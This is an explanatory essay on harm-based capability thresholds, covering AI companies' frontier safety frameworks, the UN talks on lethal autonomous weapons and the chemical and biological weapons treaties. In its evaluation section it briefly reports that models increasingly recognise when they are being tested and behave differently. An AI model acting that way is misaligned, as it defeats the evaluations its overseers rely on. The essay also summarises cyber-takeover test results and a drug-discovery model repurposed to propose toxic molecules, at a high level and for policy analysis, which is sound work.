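# Capability thresholds based on harm categories: how they fail for general-purpose AI, and where they hold

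## What a harm-based capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule or policy requires extra safeguards, a licence or a halt. It is harm-based when its drafters chose the ability in order to prevent a particular harm, such as deaths from poison gas or the failure of a power grid. Treaty negotiators, export-control officials and legislators set thresholds of this kind. Since 2023 AI companies have also set them in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

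Harm-based thresholds are easiest to set for things with a single purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, and contrasts it with narrow AI such as a chess program. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't fix a single purpose for it, and other firms build it into products that the developer may never see. Drafters who start from a harm must therefore set a threshold for a model that has thousands of other uses and may play only a small part in any given harm.

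### The four parts

Suppose an AI developer worries that criminals will use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, so that operations stop and ambulances have to go elsewhere. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.) The developer writes a threshold with four parts:

1. The harm it wants to prevent: patients die or go untreated because attackers have shut down the hospital.
2. The ability that stands in for the harm: the model can break into a defended computer network and take it over without human help.
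3. The test and the cut-off: the developer builds a practice network, lets the model attack it ten times, and treats two or more complete takeovers as crossing the line.
4. The duty that follows: no public release until safeguards stop ordinary users from drawing on the ability.

The ability and the test are both proxies, standing in for things the developer cares about but cannot measure. The developer cannot count next year's hospital shutdowns, so it looks at ability instead. Because it cannot observe ability in general either, it counts takeovers of a practice network.

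Test results may not reflect a model's real ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk, and report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Results also depend on how much text the model may process during the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites practice attacks in which results improved by up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), with no sign of levelling off, so a cut-off that doesn't specify the limit is looser than it appears. There are also complaints, collected in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025), that companies describe the ability so loosely that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model has it.

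Better tests and tighter wording would make the count a more accurate measure of the model's ability. But most of the difficulty with general-purpose AI is in predicting harm from ability, and these changes would not help with that.

Real policies have the same structure. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared the twelve that companies had published by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in all but three of them, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The duties vary more. All twelve policies describe safeguards on deployment, eleven describe protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR also found that the companies derive their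 thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

The developer in the example could have based its threshold on compute or risk instead of capability. A compute threshold would apply to any model trained with more than a certain number of operations (FLOP), whatever the model can do. A risk threshold would limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, for example by allowing no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to a hospital shutdown.

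Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP pose systemic risk. But compute is only indirectly related to harm. A threshold can fail by under-inclusion, missing things that cause the harm, or by over-inclusion, catching things that do not, and a compute threshold fails in both ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities while giving evaluators too many large models with only benign ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute predicts risk poorly because it does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model.

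Risk thresholds are at the other end of the range. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Aviation regulators can use such numbers because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little data and little understanding of how their systems fail.

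Capability thresholds fall between compute and risk thresholds, which is mainly why most companies chose them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, called them "an effective compromise" because capability is closer to risk than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had reached much the same view the year before, so it is not just a case of companies approving of their own policies. They regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability as an "imperfect proxy". But because risk estimates are not yet reliable, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and use the estimates to help set them. The case for capability thresholds therefore rests largely on what people can measure, and does not depend on capability and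 harm rising together.

Lawmakers have adopted capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

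Some thresholds are hybrids, such as the outcome-based thresholds the Frontier Model Forum describes. Their drafters start with an intolerable outcome and ask whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. Wording can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks and found that the same model could cross one worded as ability but stay below one worded as added harm.

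### Why ability and harm come apart

Three properties of general-purpose AI do most of the damage to the proxy.

An ability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The hospital's security staff want a model that can break into networks so that they can find vulnerabilities before criminals do. Koessler and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry, in which a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Testing for the ability cannot distinguish the two uses, because both rely on the same ability.

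Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. If criminals can already rent a break-in tool that works just as well, the model adds little, even if it scores highly. Measuring uplift requires a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a fixed baseline, which is what was possible at a set date, and a moving one, which is whatever exists now. The moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which several models each add too little to cross a threshold, but each becomes part of the baseline for the next.

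An indirect pathway is a route to harm that passes through other people, tools, models or many small steps, none of which is itself the named harm. A criminal attacking a hospital might ask one model to draft a polite email to the accounts office, ask another to explain an error message, and buy a stolen password from somebody else, without ever asking a model to attack the hospital. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group with international contributors, describes risks as emerging across tool use, organisational processes and social networks as well as from single outputs. It still recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

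The general argument against harm-based capability thresholds then runs as follows:

1. How much harm a model leads to depends on who uses it, in what setting and against what defences, as well as on what the model can do.
2. Someone applying a capability threshold examines only what the model can do.
3. So models on the same side of the line can differ widely in the harm they lead to.

Anterola and colleagues supply a formula that makes this precise. For a given type of attack, they write the expected yearly harm as

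$$E[H] = s \times N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, $h$ the harm per success, and $s$ a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, set to 1 for ordinary public access. A capability test mostly tells the developer about $P$. The rest depends on attackers, victims and release decisions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models each succeed in 10% of attempts to shut down a hospital, below the developer's cut-off of 20%. The first is free to download, and criminals use it for 1,000 attempts a year, shutting down 100 hospitals. The second is available only to vetted security staff, but criminals get access and make ten attempts, shutting down one hospital. A third model has the same restricted access but succeeds in 30% of attempts, so ten attempts shut down three hospitals. Only the third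 model is above the cut-off, so it is the only one that triggers any duty.

The release term can be very large. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimated that keeping added cyber harm below a billion dollars a year would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access gives. By their own account, their inputs are illustrative guesses, and the percentage depends on them. Still, a regulator could not determine from any score on a practice network whether a particular release meets that target.

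Hardly anyone disputes step 1. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release, and Bengio and colleagues write that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on where systems are deployed, how people use them and how others respond. A defender of harm-based thresholds would dispute step 2 instead.

One reply is that the threshold is only the first of two stages. In the Forum's account, a model that crosses an "enabling capability threshold" is then assessed on whether the developer can acceptably deploy it, given the model's ability, the safeguards and society's resilience. Over-inclusion then leads to little more than extra assessment. This seems right, and it corrects the claim in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that company frameworks barely cover who downstream may obtain a capability.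 Meta, for one, considers whether a release is closed, limited or open. But the second stage helps only with models that reach it, and the freely downloadable model in the hospital example never does. The reply therefore addresses over-inclusion much better than it addresses under-inclusion.

Drafters who work from threat models do consider users and settings when they choose the ability that defines a threshold, but only as those stand at the time. Attackers later acquire new tools and hospitals improve or neglect their backups, while the threshold stays the same until someone revises it. All twelve companies in METR's comparison say they will update their policies. Even so, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape, which makes the resulting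 safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

### An invented example: five steps and a silent alarm

The test itself can also cause under-inclusion, even if users and defences stay the same. Suppose the attack on the hospital has five independent steps, all of them necessary. Without a model, a criminal succeeds at each step half the time. The developer tests the steps separately, and the duty applies if the model raises the success rate at any single step to at least 90%.

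| | Success at each step | Chance of completing all five | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% at all five | $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$ | No |
| Model that helps a bit everywhere | 80% at all five | $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ | No |
| Model that excels at one step | 95% at one, 50% at four | $0.95 \times 0.5^4 \approx 6\%$ | Yes |

The model that helps a little with every step makes the attack more than ten times as likely to succeed without crossing the threshold. The specialist model crosses it but barely doubles the chance of success. Raising the chance of success at every step from $p$ to $q$ multiplies the chance of completing all $n$ steps by $(q/p)^n$, so the problem gets worse as $n$ grows.

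This calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. If the same skilled criminals succeed at every step and the same clumsy ones fail at every step, the chance of finishing rises from 50% to 80%, a much smaller relative increase. The result also changes if the model cannot help with one of the steps. If that step's chance of success stays at 5%, the chance of finishing the project rises from about 0.3% to about 2%.

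Anterola and colleagues use the same multiplication for real attacks, but they make each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the steps need not be independent. They also report results from a practice corporate network on which a full takeover takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten runs and Mythos Preview six times. Ten runs are few (the exact interval around two in ten is about 3% to 56%), but the average step count clearly leaves out how often a model completes the takeover, which matters.

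The obvious fix is to test the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues propose setting the lowest threshold for cyberattacks at the first reliable sign that a model can complete every step. This would flag the model in the second row of the table, but it would miss an attacker who splits the five steps among three models and a hired accomplice, because the test measures only what one model can do by itself.

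Anyone judging a harm-based threshold, whether in a treaty, export list, statute or company policy, can ask what it was for, what it missed, what it wrongly covered and what its defenders say.

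## The word "lethal" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have held talks on weapons that choose their own targets, always under the official heading "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Each of the treaty's protocols covers one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol, for instance, bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That harm category causes few problems because a laser built to blind people has hardly any other use.

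The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's overview, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, dates the start of the talks to 2013, when the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the experts draft rules without settling whether those rules would be binding. The group's chair, a Dutch ambassador, reminded delegates of that limit at their last session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group had worked since 2024 from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair compiled from states' proposals and kept revising.

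The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has most of the parts of a harm-based threshold. The harm is that people die because a machine decided to attack them. The text uses the ability to select and attack a target without a human as a proxy for that harm, and attaches duties to it, from outright bans to training for soldiers. But it contains no common test or cut-off, and in the December 2025 draft each state reviews its own weapons.

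### What "lethal" adds

Autonomous weapons alarmed campaigners because a machine could attack without a human decision, whether or not anybody died. "Lethal" describes an outcome that these weapons share with rifles and most other weapons, so it is the word "autonomous" that distinguishes them.

"Lethal" also describes a weapon's use more than the weapon itself. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer, a type built to shoot down incoming missiles, hit an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two crew members ejected and survived. Nobody could have told from the gun's design whether that engagement would be lethal.

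Taken literally, "lethal" would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. It would exempt a drone that picked people out of a crowd by itself and sprayed them with a blinding chemical. It would also exempt an autonomous weapon that wrecked an unstaffed pumping station, even if people downstream died of cholera a month later as a result. The laws of war already apply to both, since they protect civilian objects and prohibit unnecessary suffering as well as unlawful killing.

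For reasons like these, many participants leave out "lethal". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses the term "autonomous weapon systems". A US Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines an "autonomous weapon system" without mentioning killing.

Negotiators have practical reasons to keep the word "lethal". It is in the group's mandate, so states that want to remove it need the consent of states that don't. The word also gives negotiators a reason to set aside radar jammers and interceptors that hit only missiles, which few people want to ban. A narrower subject is easier to agree on when every party has a veto.

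For a while, the drafters kept the word "lethal" but wrote the text so that the word excluded almost nothing. The December 2025 draft was about "lethal" systems, but its definition did not mention death. Under a separate line, a system still counted if someone could use it merely to injure people or damage objects.

The group's final report, adopted in September 2026, changed the definition. Paragraph 25 now describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", as quoted by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair's draft from earlier in 2026 did not include the loss-of-life condition, as Sari (2026) shows in a separate working paper on target selection. In August, before the change, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the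 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the July draft's definition as "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it.

How much the added words exclude depends on how one reads them. If "capable of" governs the whole phrase, any system that could kill somebody meets the condition, including almost everything with an explosive warhead. On a narrower reading, the system's normal way of engaging targets must kill people, and a government could argue that a weapon built to destroy radars is excluded. The broad reading fits the grammar better, but any government that wants to exempt a weapon can now invoke the narrow one. A drone that sprays chemicals and reliably leaves people alive is excluded under both readings.

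The ICRC would rather define the worst weapons by their targets. Its working paper proposes a ban on autonomous systems that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile (the pattern the sensors look for) represents a person. This proxy seems closer to what people fear, and inspectors could in principle check it by looking at the design. It would cover the spraying drone but not the missile-defence gun. It would also permit an autonomous weapon that recognises tanks and kills the crews inside, so the proposal depends little on lethality as such.

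### Five definitions and three systems

Definitions of "autonomous" vary even more. The easiest way to see the differences is to apply each definition to the same three systems:

- A missile-defence gun such as Phalanx, which in automatic mode detects an incoming missile and fires before a crew could react.
- A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, for example, hunts for radar signals.
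- Software that recommends targets. It combines sources such as phone records and drone video into a list, and an officer approves or rejects each entry.

The US military has used its definition since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the key part, which is that the weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS points out that this is a functional test, based on the human's role rather than on what the system is made of. The gun meets it, and so does the munition if it can attack without confirmation.

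China took a very different approach in a 2018 working paper for the experts. It listed five basic characteristics: lethality, no human intervention during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon once started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns and goes beyond what humans expected. The gun lacks several of these, since its crew can switch it off and it doesn't learn, and Harpy doesn't learn either. An army would have little use for a weapon with all five, and its indiscriminate effect would already make it unlawful, so states could support a ban on such weapons without giving anything up.

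British doctrine from 2011 had the same effect in a different way. The Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon of the time came close to doing. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments. Present-day language models can take a loosely worded aim and work out steps towards it, so the software that recommends targets may now be closer to meeting the British definition than the gun or the munition.

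The experts' draft of December 2025 resembles the American wording. It applies to any combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A system still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. Otherwise, the maker of a Harpy could say that a human had chosen the target by entering the radar signals it should look for.

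| Does the definition cover it? | Missile-defence gun | Loitering munition | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, if it can attack without confirmation | No, while a human approves each target |
| China's list, 2018 | No | No | No |
| British doctrine, 2011 | No | No | No, though it may follow intent best |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, if it can attack without confirmation | No, while a human approves each target |
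| Experts' report, September 2026 | Yes, if the ability to kill is enough | Yes, if it can attack without confirmation | Perhaps, as a component |

The gun is the main example of over-inclusion. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) calls defensive systems the most common autonomous weapons, so a functional definition most often covers equipment that navies have used for decades and that few campaigners want to ban. The Pentagon handles this with an exemption from review. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The December draft only left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

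Many loitering munitions have one mode in which an operator confirms the strike and another in which nobody does. Drafters write "can" so that such a munition stays in the category whichever mode it is in. If the definition were based on use, the munition would go in and out of the category whenever a soldier changed the setting. A capability threshold works well here because the ability is a built-in function of an identifiable object.

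### Software that recommends targets

None of the five definitions clearly covers Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, which may be the system that has contributed to the most deaths. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts of it from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

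At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Because a human would have intervened every time, Lavender would stay outside the Geneva definition even if every detail of the reporting is right. The software only passes a name to an officer, who passes a target to a pilot, so no single step is an autonomous weapon killing someone.

This gap looks especially odd given two of the draft's duties. The December text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and obliges states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Both duties would help an officer with 20 seconds and a long list, but they apply only to systems that meet the definition. Under this text, an army that adds a hurried human approval step therefore escapes the rules on adequate human judgement.

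A defender of the draft could answer that the gap is deliberate. When a human decides, existing law already requires the officer to distinguish fighters from civilians and cancel a disproportionate attack, whatever software produced the name. The draft restates that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, covers all weapons and methods. This answer is fair on legal responsibility but less convincing on prevention, because the case for new rules on autonomous weapons was that the existing ones might not be enough when machines work at this speed.

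General-purpose AI makes the gap wider. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reporting that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, and in the war with Iran. They accessed it through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. ARI argues that the spread of modern AI into many more military tasks has replaced autonomy itself as the most urgent issue. Lavender was built for targeting, but a model such as Claude also summarises reports and ranks options for hospitals and insurers, and it uses the same abilities when the reports concern an air-defence site.

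Anthropic drew its line at much the same place as the diplomats. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The dispute concerned the last step in an attack, and neither exception would stop a model from helping an officer choose whom to attack.

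The definition in the September 2026 report might cover some of this software, possibly by accident. Earlier drafts covered only technological components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon system. The final wording requires only that components be "operating together". The chair told delegates that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a program may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire, and this combination can change from one attack to the next. Since the definition also depends on capability, equipment might count merely because it could feed into an autonomous attack, and states might then have to review its legality as they do for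 new weapons.

If Sari is right, the same language model would be part of a lethal autonomous weapon in a network whose drones can fire by themselves, but not in one where an officer approves each strike. Its developer could not determine which case applied by testing the model. Similarly, CSIS argues that officials still picture a drone when they read the American definition, though software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can itself "select and engage". That argument applies to software that controls weapons, but not to software that only makes recommendations.

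### Banning some systems and restricting others

Supporters of a treaty mostly answer these problems with a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The definition then doesn't have to separate good weapons from bad ones. It can include the missile-defence gun, because the gun would be restricted rather than banned.

The December 2025 draft prohibits systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with IHL. It also prohibits armies from using a system if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. For other systems, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should be able to deactivate the system in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning without human intervention.

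A ship's gun passes easily because it fires at fast objects close to the ship, for a few seconds, while a crew stands by to switch it off. A munition that may circle for hours over a town is harder to justify, though less so over open sea. These conditions concern where, when and against what people use the weapon, which a capability threshold leaves out. A commander can control them, but the developer of a downloadable AI model cannot limit where or how many times people use it, so the conditions suit a weapon much better than such a model.

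Critics object that the upper tier adds little. Most of what the draft prohibits is already illegal under IHL. The ICRC endorsed the July version as a basis for negotiation but complained that it had no ban on systems that target people and had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but other targets can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it does so, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

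The ICRC also found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since those people might be wounded or trying to surrender. It expects such weapons, once they exist, to spread to police forces and armed groups. It continues to make its case in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which argues for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

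These additions would make the upper tier substantive, but they would not cover Lavender, because a system has to meet the definition before either tier applies. The two-stage thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness.

### Whether the definition caused the stalemate

After 13 years the talks have produced no binding rules, and one explanation is that nobody could agree on what the subject was. This explanation has some merit, because China's list and the American directive describe almost entirely different sets of weapons. Two governments could therefore both favour a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" without agreeing on which weapons to ban. The definition was still in dispute in the final session, when the chair put paragraph 25 first on the agenda with about 30 hours of meeting time left.

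The rival explanation is that the major military powers do not want binding rules and argue over definitions as a respectable way to delay. In autumn 2026 the parties settled on a definition and then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, which makes their decision a good test of this explanation.

Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons. Eleven weeks later, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia. The US favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing international humanitarian law already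 governs the technology, and neither position depends on what counts as autonomous.

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ziegler, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), relays a Swiss news summary that puts the figure at nearly 100.

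The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the agreed mandate as diluted.

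Support for a treaty had also grown while the definition was still unsettled, and those who most wanted rules did not see the definition as a reason to wait. Automated Decision Research (2026), in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, counted 42 governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, found that the final report omitted some of the progress made but was good enough to start from.

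The US has had a workable definition of lethal autonomous weapons since 2012, but this has not made it more willing to agree to a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons. Support for voluntary commitments has also declined. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that more than 60 countries signed a non-binding blueprint on military AI in 2024, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor.

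The test is imperfect because the September definition bound nobody, so states could accept it at little risk. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the text as "a technical reference" and called the definition descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation. If the text were binding, governments would have more reason to dispute each word, and their agreement on paragraph 25 might not hold.

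Even so, the evidence points to a lack of political will as the main cause of the stalemate. If the definition had been the main obstacle, settling it even provisionally should have changed the position of at least one of the main opponents, and there is no sign that it did. The definition matters more for what a treaty would cover if the opponents ever agreed to one. The September wording would cover many loitering munitions and probably the missile-defence gun, but not an officer approving a machine's list every 20 seconds.

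## Chemical and biological weapons: lists backed by a rule about purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, rely on the purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by what it is intended for. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons define their subject by what a machine can do. That approach would fail for poison gas, because ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals to make plastics and dyes and to clean water. The purpose criterion is among the most widely accepted rules for a dual-use field, since almost every state has joined both treaties. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a United Nations overview, lists 189 parties to the BWC.

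### How the purpose criterion works

Article II of the CWC, in the text published by the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that oversees the treaty, does begin with an ability. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. This covers chlorine, tear gas and, at a high enough dose, most medicines, so it excludes very little. Article II then treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it passes two tests:

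1. The holder intends it for a permitted purpose. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.
2. Its types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes".

The second test gives outsiders a way to check the first, because inspectors can measure how much of a substance a laboratory holds but cannot observe its intentions. Suppose a cancer laboratory keeps a few milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, for experiments on tumour cells. It passes both tests. If it had ten kilograms, it would fail the second test, whatever its director said about the purpose.

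The BWC takes the same approach. Article I, reproduced by National Academies Press, bans germs and toxins unless a peaceful use, such as making vaccines or protective equipment, justifies both the kind and the amount. A vaccine maker may therefore grow anthrax. Article I also bans equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the US took this to mean items that could have no other use, or that someone intended to be capable of hostile use. It adds that few items would meet those criteria.

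A rule about purpose is effective only if compliance can be checked, and the BWC has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the US rejected the draft.

Holders can also stretch a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the CWC permits. The treaty's parties took until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

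### What the schedules add

The CWC has inspectors, and three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine where they look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose" (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025), such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments declare the sites that make or use scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites to check the declarations.

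The schedules don't define what a chemical weapon is. Article II states that they identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". A chemical can therefore be on a schedule and legal, or on no schedule and illegal:

| | On a schedule? | Does the CWC forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | No |
| Chlorine in a cylinder dropped on a town | No | Yes |
| A few milligrams of ricin in a cancer laboratory | Yes, Schedule 1 | No |
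| A Novichok agent used for a poisoning in 2018 | Not until 2020 | Yes |
| Tear gas fired by police at a riot | No | No |
| Tear gas fired by an army as a method of warfare | No | Yes |

The chlorine example in the second row comes from Syria, which joined the CWC in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Other countries helped to remove and destroy them. Syria kept its chlorine, as every country does. From 2014, helicopters dropped chlorine on opposition-held towns. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped two cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 named people. The Syrian government had denied using chemical weapons. The treaty already banned these attacks, because chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to use it as one.

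But the purpose criterion did not prevent the attacks. Inspectors had little reason to monitor chlorine and would have found nothing wrong if they had visited a waterworks. It did give investigators grounds to assign blame afterwards. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights over earlier attacks with sarin and chlorine.

Novichok agents are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The Skripals survived, but a local woman exposed to the discarded poison died that July. The poison was not on any of the treaty's schedules, but it was still a chemical weapon. In November 2019 the parties voted to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first additions in the treaty's history, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August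 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

Updating the schedules took 27 months, and within three months of the update Navalny was poisoned with a chemical they didn't list. If the schedules had defined the crime, that chemical would have been legal. The CWC bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so an omission from the schedules only means that inspectors have one fewer place to look.

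### Lists and newly designed poisons

AI makes omissions from the lists more likely, because it can propose substances that nobody has made. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

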